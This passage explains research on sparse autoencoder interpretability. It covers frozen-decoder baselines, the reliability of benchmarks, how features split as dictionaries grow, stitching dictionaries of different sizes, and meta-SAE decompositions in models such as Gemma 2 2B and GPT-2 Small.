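A soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction $w$ that starts at $w_0$ can turn towards any perpendicular direction $y$ as far as

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,y,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $y$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a latent pointing straight at the feature, but it doesn't rule out a latent that leans heavily towards it.

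They also tried tighter limits. The table gives their results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the room for movement worked out from the formula:

| Dictionary | Highest similarity a latent can reach with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen at 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
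| Soft-frozen at 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen at 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 1 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing works almost as well when the decoder's movement is restricted, but much worse when the decoder cannot move at all, so small movements may account for much of the editing performance. Korznikov and colleagues instead hypothesize that the soft-frozen results reflect *lazy training*, in which an autoencoder learns to pick useful combinations from a large stock of nearly random directions. In one ordinary run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to where they began.

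The comparisons covered two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, with three training runs each. Full training was significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

### Which part of the dictionary does each metric test?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps explain the frozen results. Chanin took a trained dictionary for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent still fired on the same text but added some other latent's direction. The label score stayed at 0.79 and the score for probing with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, but the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

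Label scores and probes depend only on when latents fire. They cannot detect a random decoder, so dictionaries with frozen decoders unsurprisingly do well on them. The frozen encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7, where guessing gets 0.5. Chanin also made a dictionary with entirely random weights, matched for sparsity. It scored 0.69 for labels against 0.79, 0.74 for five-latent probing against 0.86, and 0.29 for causal editing. Wholly random dictionaries clearly do worse, but without the baseline, 0.74 could easily pass for a mediocre real result. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any property by chance.

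Causal editing tests a feature by intervening on the model. The test takes a prompt about Paris and replaces some latent values with those from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages these two requirements, so an edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.56 is rather weak. At the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a frozen one had very little improvement over 0.5 to match.

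The test also gives little evidence about any single latent, because an automatic search chooses which latents to swap and can select thousands of them. Swapping that many at once can succeed even if none of them means "France". Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that, for the country a city is in, the search selected 2,828 latents in a TopK dictionary and 12,900 in a ReLU one, out of about 65,000 in each.

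The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that these autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version criticizes the metrics instead and calls the findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports the revised conclusion much better. A score of 0.87 doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's features, since a heavily constrained dictionary can get the same score. This doesn't mean that trained latents are meaningless, and they did measurably better on several of the tests.

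### What stronger evidence would look like

The easiest improvement is to report every score next to a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random starts, and comparing their scores with the new design's separately for each metric. The gap is large on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes tests that match related items, such as formal mathematical statements or terms in different languages. A trained dictionary beat a random one of equal width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, and on the main tasks the random one did worse than the model's raw activations. Baselines also help show whether training has finished. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in small training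 runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the decoder directions from different runs were barely more alike than random ones.

The most relevant evidence for a claim about a single latent is the effect of removing it at its ordinary strength in many different contexts. Hoang and colleagues did this on Gemma 2 2B. For each context, they ran the rest of the model on the dictionary's reconstruction, once with the latent and once without, and recorded how the next-token scores changed. Using the reconstruction both times keeps the dictionary's errors out of the comparison. They also checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

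Latents involved in recalling facts tended to have effects that varied within a few directions, while those involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt had effects that scattered widely. The model can still use a latent whose effects scatter. If a latent helps the model copy whatever word came after an earlier phrase, removing it should affect a different word each time. Such a latent could be readable and important to the computation but of little use for steering.

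To show convincingly that a model uses the feature a latent is named for, researchers would need to predict, before the experiment, how removing the latent will affect the model in each context. Removing a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, for example, should make the model worse at continuing texts about the bridge in several languages, but have little effect on how it continues texts about other bridges. Removing a latent of similar strength from a frozen dictionary should not have these effects.

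## What changes when the dictionary grows?

A label applies to one latent in one dictionary. In a wider dictionary trained on the same activations, that latent may have split into several. The wider dictionary will probably also have latents for things the smaller one did not cover. Splitting and new coverage happen together, and much of the research on dictionary width is about telling them apart.

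### Base64 and the mathematical "the"

Bricken and colleagues first reported splitting in 2023, in the dictionaries for their one-layer transformer. One example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a single latent fired on all base64 text. In the dictionary with 4,096, three latents together covered roughly the same tokens. With 16,384, there were many more base64 latents.

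Two of the three latents were easy to name, since one preferred letters and the other digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. Tokenization probably explains this difference. Two digits in a row normally form one token, so a token made of digits is usually followed by something else, even in a random string.

The third latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the examples that most strongly activated each of the three latents, and only the third latent's examples contained readable ASCII text (plain English characters). They had not expected the model to distinguish between kinds of base64.

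Their other main example was a latent that fired on "the" in mathematical prose. In the largest of the three dictionaries, it had split by subject, and the words that each latent promoted had changed to match:

| Dictionary width | Where the latent fires on "the" | Words it promotes next |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
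| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The autoencoder's training does not use the model's predictions, so the match between the two columns is some evidence that this split follows a distinction the model itself makes.

Splitting also explained what had looked like a bug. In the narrow dictionaries, many latents fired on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was odd because a model can learn what tends to follow a given token without using its MLP. In wider dictionaries, the "P" latent split into many latents, each firing on "P" in a different context and promoting different continuations. The narrow dictionaries had too few latents to separate these contexts.

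### Why the result is not a family tree

It is tempting to picture all this as a tree, with broad latents at the top and ever finer ones below. To check, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to decide which latents in different dictionaries were related. Ordinary cosine similarity between two latents' activations works badly when one is much broader than the other. Suppose a broad latent fires on 100 tokens, a narrow one fires on 10 of the same tokens, and every activation equals 1. Their cosine similarity is

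$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32,$$

although the narrow latent lies entirely inside the broad one. The researchers therefore used a *masked* cosine similarity. They computed the similarity only on tokens where the first latent fires, then only on tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. In this example the larger value is 1.

They linked any two latents that scored above about 0.4, partly to keep the graph small enough to draw. The resulting graph was "more complex than a tree". Latents merged as well as split, so a latent in the wide dictionary could descend from several in the narrow one. The measure did not catch everything, since the researchers found the refined "P" latents by reading through them.

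Splitting also occurs in much larger models. Templeton and colleagues found a "San Francisco" latent in their 1-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. It split into two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one, all with decoder directions close to the original's. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents nearby. The smallest dictionary had no equivalent, and even its nearest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

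### Stitching two dictionaries together

The earthquake latents are only one case. To find out how much of a larger dictionary is new, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Leask and colleagues later developed the method further. It relies on the fact that a reconstruction is just a sum of contributions, so contributions from two dictionaries can go into the same sum:

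$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,w_i + \sum_{j \in L} g_j(x)\,v_j.$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents from the smaller dictionary, with activations $f_i$ and decoder directions $w_i$, and $L$ is the set taken from the larger one, with activations $g_j$ and decoder directions $v_j$. The bias $b$ is a weighted average of the two decoder biases, which are almost identical.

If an imported latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the reconstruction error should fall. If the smaller dictionary already has that information, the stitched reconstruction includes it twice. For example, if an activation contains 2 units of some direction and each dictionary has a latent that supplies all of it, the stitched reconstruction contains 4 units and the error rises.

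There are far too many combinations of latents to test them all, so the researchers sorted the latents by geometry first. With the 768-latent and 1,536-latent dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, the procedure was:

1. Compare each decoder direction in the larger dictionary with every direction in the smaller one, and keep the highest cosine similarity.
2. Call the latent *novel* if this value is 0.7 or less, and a *reconstruction latent* if it is higher.
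3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that it resembles above the same threshold. Then swap each linked group, taking out the old members and putting in the new ones.

By the end of step 4, the smaller dictionary has become the larger one. Leask and colleagues repeated this at each doubling up to 12,288 latents. Adding novel latents raised L0, the number of latents active on each input. Swapping lowered L0 on average, because the larger dictionary represents similar information with fewer active latents. Most individual swaps raised the error, so part of the benefit of a wider dictionary is greater sparsity rather than greater accuracy.

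Bussmann and Leask also added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary on its own:

| Type of latent | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity 0.7 or less) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the 768-latent dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary has about 18% less error than the 768-latent one, so the novel latents alone account for roughly half of the improvement, though at a higher L0.

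One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only 0.35 and fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". Where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice as much as the larger dictionary's error. The smaller dictionary is therefore missing some of the information on those texts. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and the two are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99.

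The randomness of training could explain some of the novel latents, but nowhere near all of them. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. In the pair of different sizes, only 57% of the larger dictionary's latents had one.

### What "novel" does and does not mean here

The threshold is the weak point of the method. Bussmann and Leask call 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, although it is close to the point where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it. For dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to use 0.4. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarities form a continuous distribution, so a threshold creates two groups where the data may have no gap. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Figures such as the table's 43% new latents for this pair therefore depend a good deal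 on the threshold.

The cosine similarity test can also misclassify a latent that only combines old ones. A latent that combined two perpendicular old latents equally would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with each, and would only just count as a reconstruction latent. With three, the similarity would fall to $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, and the latent would count as novel without containing any new concept. The error test should usually catch such a latent, because it would duplicate existing content and make the reconstruction worse. Leask and colleagues found reconstruction latents with several parents in the smaller dictionary, which fits the earlier finding that latents merge as well as split.

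If larger dictionaries are partly redundant, it might help to collect only their new latents. Bussmann and Leask tried this by going through their dictionaries in order of size, keeping only the latents unlike any already collected, and retraining the decoder. The resulting "Frankenstein" dictionary had 40,214 latents and a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. However, these combined dictionaries have far more latents active at a time. One with 10,485 latents had an average of about 110 active (its L0), compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size. An ordinary autoencoder would also reconstruct better if its training allowed that many active latents, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from combining dictionaries.

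### Which concepts get a latent of their own?

Templeton and colleagues investigated how large a dictionary has to be before it is likely to contain a latent for a particular concept. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. The label "mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just specific enough.

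Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet even in the 34-million-latent dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the search could have missed a latent that ranked below the top five or had a vague label.

Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended mostly on how often the concept came up. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing names that were single words with few other meanings. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and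 the frequency cutoff was similar in all four categories.

The cutoff followed a simple rule. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}},$$

where a live latent is one that isn't dead. The largest dictionary had 33.6 million latents, but 65% of them were dead, leaving about 12 million. One divided by 12 million is about $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$, or roughly 83 mentions in a billion tokens. The same calculation for all three dictionaries gives:

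| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | One mention in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | One mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | One mention in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but because so many of them died, it represents concepts only about 11 times rarer.

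Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rule may come from Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item in a collection has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary's live latents went to the most common concepts first, the rarest concept with a latent would have a frequency proportional to one over the number of live latents.

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents, some 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If each latent also needs a fixed number of examples of its concept during training, the training data must grow by the same factor. The computation required is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise by a factor of $83^2$, or nearly 7,000. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude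 short of finding every feature in the model. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take far more computation than training the model itself had taken.

It isn't clear whether the limit comes from Sonnet's training data or the dictionaries', because the two were similar and a concept rare in one was rare in the other. If the dictionary's own data is what matters, a researcher could help by training it on text where the concept is common. Work on images provides a little evidence that frequency matters. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a search for a latent for birds with purple underparts retrieved four images, none of which showed purple underparts. The paper suggests that too few birds in the collection have them for the autoencoder to learn a dedicated latent.

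### A missing latent is not missing information

A dictionary can represent a concept without having a latent for it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The reconstruction would contain that information even though no label mentioned the city. A search or monitor that looked for a "New York City" latent would therefore fail.

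So the absence of a latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, or even that the dictionary has lost it. A better test is whether the reconstruction gets worse on texts about the concept, as it did for "make sure". Such losses can go unnoticed in averages. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on models trained to play board games, where researchers know the exact position and can check whether the latents capture it. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents captured the position better than those with 4,096, but the usual measures, which don't use the known positions, did not distinguish between them.

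### Counting splits with probes

Cosine similarity can show that two latents are related, but not that one concept is split between them. To test for this, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used k-sparse probes, which are limited to $k$ latents. If adding a second latent makes the probe much better, the concept was probably spread over both. The probes had to identify the first letter of a word from Gemma 2 2B's activations, a task chosen because its answers are easy to check.

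In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one latent fired on tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". A probe using both latents had a clearly higher F1 score than a probe using only one. For the letter "N", adding latents to the probe made little difference.

Suppose 82 of every 100 tokens beginning with "L" are lower-case, and both latents work perfectly on their own share. The lower-case latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.82, so its F1 score is

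$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.82}{1 + 0.82} \approx 0.90.$$

Adding the upper-case latent raises the score from 0.9 to 1. This increase is at the upper end of the 0.05 to 0.1 range that Chanin and colleagues saw for real splits. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the score by more than 0.03.

This split does no harm, because both latents are easy to find and name, and anyone who wants "starts with L" can use the two together. Someone studying capitalisation would even prefer them separate. Bussmann and Leask mention another harmless split in a reply to a reader. A single weekday latent in their smallest dictionary became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and the rest in a dictionary with 49,152 latents, and the original direction was close to the average of the new ones.

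Other splits are much harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 Small, from a task in which the model reads a sentence with two names and must identify who receives something. A binary property of the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts, the sets hardly overlapped, and nobody could see what the prompts in a set had in common. A probe can count the latents in both kinds of split, but a person has to look at them to judge whether they mean anything.

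The probe method needs labelled examples, and it misses small pieces of a feature. If a probe has perfect precision and already covers 94% of cases, its F1 score is 0.97. A latent that supplied the last 6% would only just count as a split, and one that supplied 3% would not.

Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter in sparser dictionaries, those with a lower L0. Two dictionaries of the same width can therefore divide a concept differently if one allows more latents to be active at once.

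### Does it level off?

The shrinking gains in reconstruction seen in GPT-2 Small also appear in larger models. Shi and colleagues report a curve that other researchers fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the share of variance left unexplained at width $d$ is about

$$0.186 + 2.708\,d^{-0.317}.$$

On this curve, a dictionary of 16,384 latents leaves 31% unexplained, and one with about a million leaves 22%. Even an infinitely wide dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained, but that figure is extrapolated from one family of dictionaries, and other methods might explain some of the remainder. Dictionaries of every size also tend to do poorly on the same texts.

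Splitting may continue even after a curve levels off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. The experiment used a small network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three simple logical tasks with four bits each, so there was a known limit on how many meaningful features it could have. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. When the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the number was still rising at the largest dictionary size.

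*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the standard objective with unlimited width allows splitting to continue until there is one latent per data point. With a suitable penalty, however, a dictionary can stop splitting in a simple enough setting. Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, so if the count keeps rising, the dictionary could be finding more real distinctions or cutting old ones into smaller pieces.

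## Are the pieces finer concepts, combinations or fragments?

Counting splits doesn't show what the pieces are. When one "the" latent in a narrow dictionary gives way to many in a wide one, there are three ways to read the change. The pieces may be *finer concepts*, distinctions that the model itself draws and that the narrow dictionary had no room for. They may be *combinations*, in which one latent stands for two or more simpler features that often occur together. Or they may be *fragments*, parts of one feature that match no distinction the model uses. Each reading makes its own predictions:

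| If the pieces are | Their decoder directions should | Their activating texts should share | Swapping one piece for another should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer concepts | Have a common part, plus a part of their own | A distinction that someone can name | Change the output in a way specific to that distinction |
| Combinations | Be sums of directions that recur across the dictionary | Two or more familiar properties | Change the output just as swapping the simpler features would |
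| Fragments | Differ in no systematic way | Nothing beyond the original feature | Make no consistent difference |

A single dictionary could contain all three kinds, so the question has to be asked separately for each split.

### The "true features" conjecture

The finer-concepts reading comes from Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured in 2023 that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form groups of very similar features, and the model would pack the directions in each group tightly together. A small dictionary can't give each feature its own latent, so it returns less specific latents that cover about the same features.

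Bricken and colleagues expected such groups because similar features tend to require similar outputs. A model might have several features for full stops, each for a different context, but nearly all of them should predict a space followed by a capital letter. If they push the model towards the same next tokens, their directions should lie close together. Earlier toy models of superposition had no shared outputs of this kind, so Bricken and colleagues thought the theory was missing something important.

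If the conjecture is right, dictionary width matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary is a "summary" of the model's features and a larger one adds detail. Latents that look odd, such as the one that fired on every "P", would make sense once split further, and those that look too narrow would make sense on close inspection, as the base64 latents did.

Taken literally, the conjecture requires splitting to stop at the model's own distinctions, but the training objective does not guarantee this. Dorrell showed that splitting in an unlimited dictionary can continue down to single data points. Bricken and colleagues were themselves agnostic about whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

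### Why sparsity rewards combinations

Demian Till argued for a different explanation, that the sparsity penalty causes splitting. If two features often occur together, an autoencoder can lower its penalty by giving the pair one latent instead of activating two. Splitting would then be weak evidence of how finely the model divides the world. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) summarises and tests this explanation.

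Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one per colour-shape pair, needs only one.

Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions $b$ and $s$, both of length one, and both are present at strength 1. The activation is $b + s$. The six-latent dictionary rebuilds it with two activations of 1, so the L1 cost is 2. The "blue square" latent must also have a direction of length one, which is $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, so it needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$:

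$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}} = b + s.$$

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the L1 norm falls from 2 to about 1.41. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.28. This reduction doesn't depend on blue things being square more often than chance. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but it has a similar incentive to combine features, because using one latent for two features allows another latent to be active.

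One limit on the incentive to combine features is the number of latents required. Representing 100 colours and 100 shapes takes 200 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 10,000 if each pairing does, so most dictionaries have room for only the most common pairings. A larger dictionary has room for more of them, which would look just like feature splitting. Till also worried that common pairings might use up latents and leave rare simple features with none.

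A latent is also limited by its fixed direction, which suits only one ratio of strengths. If blue is present at strength 1 and square at 0.5, the "blue square" latent fits best with an activation of 1.06, which leaves a squared error of 0.125. The L1 norm falls from 1.5 to 1.06, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ that lowers the penalty by only 0.088, so the two separate latents are better. The dictionary could add "blue square" latents for other ratios, but that would mean still more latents with almost the same label.

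This account fits the mathematical "the" fairly well. Bricken and colleagues found many latents that respond to a particular token in a particular context, and noted that small dictionaries often have latents for the token alone or the context alone instead. We would expect this if "the" and "abstract algebra" were separate features that a wide dictionary had joined.

The words that these latents promote could also come from two separate features added together. A feature for "the" should raise the scores of nouns, and a feature for algebra should raise the scores of algebra words. Their sum would raise the scores of algebra nouns such as "quotient" and "subgroup" the most. The match between input and output suggests that the model tracks both properties, but it doesn't show that the model stores "the, in algebra" as a unit.

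Combining features also makes the simple latents less reliable. A "blue square" latent makes the activations sparser only if the "blue" and "square" latents don't fire when it does, which is one way absorption can arise.

### A toy test and its critics

Anders and colleagues tested Till's argument on data whose features they had chosen. Each input contained either $x_1$ or $x_2$, and either $y_1$ or $y_2$. A toy model compressed the four features into two dimensions, with $x_1$ opposite $x_2$ on one axis and $y_1$ opposite $y_2$ on the other. Autoencoders trained on those two dimensions mostly learned the diagonals, which represent pairs such as $x_2$ with $y_1$. They learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the strengths of the two features in each input varied independently.

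Showing the autoencoders single features on 75% of inputs made them more likely to learn single features, but they still did not do so reliably. Penalising similarity between decoder directions, as Till had proposed, did not help either. The angles between the four diagonals are the same as those between the four axes, so the penalty is the same for both solutions.

Readers objected that the experiment was not a fair test. When both strengths are equal, every input lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural description of the data. Evan Anders agreed that the real features of that dataset were not the intended ones. The setup also has four pairs and four single features, so representing the pairs takes no extra latents. With larger sets, where pairs would far outnumber single features, Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to learn the single features instead.

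One reader went further and called the result a success for the autoencoder, which had found four good directions in data that contained no trace of the axes the researchers had in mind. That seems right for the dataset with equal strengths. Calling a combination a mistake requires some standard besides the activations, and in a language model the obvious one is what the later layers do with those activations.

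### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

If wide dictionaries are full of combinations, it should be possible to break their latents into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder rather than on the language model's activations. Each training example is one latent's direction, and the meta-SAE learns to rebuild it from a few *meta-latents*.

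They took a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small, which gave them 49,152 training examples, and trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents. On average, four meta-latents were active for each latent. GPT-4o-mini first labelled the ordinary latents. It then labelled each meta-latent by looking for what the latents that used it had in common. Some of the decompositions read like lists of associations:

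| Latent | Meta-latents that rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists and their work; German; famous people; electricity; outer space; words with an initial capital "E" |
| Rugby | Ireland; playing sports; sports leagues; words that begin with "R" |
| Android operating system | Operating systems; cities in California; mobile phones |

To test whether such lists were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own label from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

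The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports their view that latents in large dictionaries are often built from the latents of smaller ones.

The weak point is that the meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is still far more than chance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. But if the 55.47% figure held for a typical latent, the rebuilt direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the original, an angle of about 42 degrees.

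The finer-concepts reading predicts a similar result. If the model has separate features for many physicists, and these features have similar effects on the output, their directions will share a large part. A meta-SAE would find this shared part, which researchers would label "scientists". If half of the Einstein direction's squared length were common to all physicists and half were particular to Einstein, the figure would be close to the one Leask and colleagues found. So the result shows that directions in large dictionaries share a great deal of structure and can be broken into parts. It doesn't show that the parts are the model's real units, and Leask and colleagues say that their methods do not identify such units.

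### A combination can still be a unit

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that latents like the one for Einstein blend simpler features, but says that Einstein "may still be a good use of a dictionary element". A good argument for this is that "famous German scientist" describes Max Planck equally well, and a model that knows different facts about the two men must represent more than the properties they share. By contrast, almost everything one might predict about a blue square follows from its being blue and square.

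Arithmetic is a clearer case. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary trained to imitate a model's computations, with a separate latent for each sum the model can perform. Each of these latents combines two numbers, but neither number determines the answer alone, so treating the pair as a unit is useful for producing the answer. A model may therefore use a latent as a whole even if the latent can be decomposed.

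Levinson also tried to prevent blended latents during training. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main autoencoder, and the main one pays a penalty for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. If $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction, the penalty for that latent is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i - \hat{w}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

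where $\sigma^2$ sets how close a reconstruction has to be before it counts. The penalty is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly and approaches 0 for one that it cannot rebuild.

On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. It raised the average fuzzing score by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the matched latents, 51.6% improved, so the change is real but small. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made the firing correlations worse and increased the error by up to 19.6%. Levinson suggests that a stronger penalty forces directions apart even when what they share reflects real structure in the data.

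In these examples, latents split according to how a word is used, which is surprising if one expects the penalty to break "Einstein" into "German" and "scientist". A latent for the word "too" gave way to separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", and a latent for "let" became three, for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. These look like finer concepts, since the senses of "too" have little in common apart from the spelling. Yet four of the five new latents were harder to label, with lower fuzzing scores than the latent they came from. The "me too" latent scored 0.174, against 0.727 for the original.

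### When the pieces match nothing

The best evidence for fragments comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025). They studied a task for which earlier researchers had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small works. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The three properties that matter are the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

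Since they knew these properties, they could build a *supervised dictionary* to compare with the autoencoders. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is simply the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximated each activation $a$ as

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average and each $u$ is the vector for that property's value in the sentence. To change the recipient from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then made the same prediction as it did with an activation from a real sentence about Mary. This gives the autoencoders a realistic target, because it shows how much control a dictionary with the right concepts can provide.

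The autoencoders could make an edit of the same size, removing one latent and adding another. L1 autoencoders, the original design, did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Newer designs, especially TopK, were competitive with it when the researchers trained them on the task's own sentences and searched for the best latents for each edit. L1 autoencoders trained on general web text did worse still. A baseline with a frozen decoder also did much worse, so the learned directions contribute to the control.

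Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, to guard against an extreme version of the blue square example. A dictionary with about 100,000 latents could have a separate latent for every combination of recipient, repeated name and order. Each sentence would then need only one active latent, but swapping that latent would change all three properties at once.

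The *over-splitting* appeared at one attention head, in the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders trained on the task split it into the ten or more unreadable latents described earlier.

Spare capacity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the autoencoders mostly missed other properties in the same vector. Removing the repeated name affected the model's answer about as much as removing the recipient. Yet in the most successful setting, the autoencoders had a reasonably accurate latent (F1 of at least 0.5) for 85% of recipients but only 10% of repeated names. The vectors for repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers weakened the recipient vectors, more latents for repeated names appeared. So an autoencoder can split a two-valued property many times and still have no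 latent for other features that the model uses.

### Why an autoencoder would make fragments

The researchers first asked whether over-splitting was just overfitting, in which case the pieces should change with the random initialization or the training data. The pieces did change, but latents from different runs and datasets were more alike than expected by chance, so overfitting cannot be the only cause.

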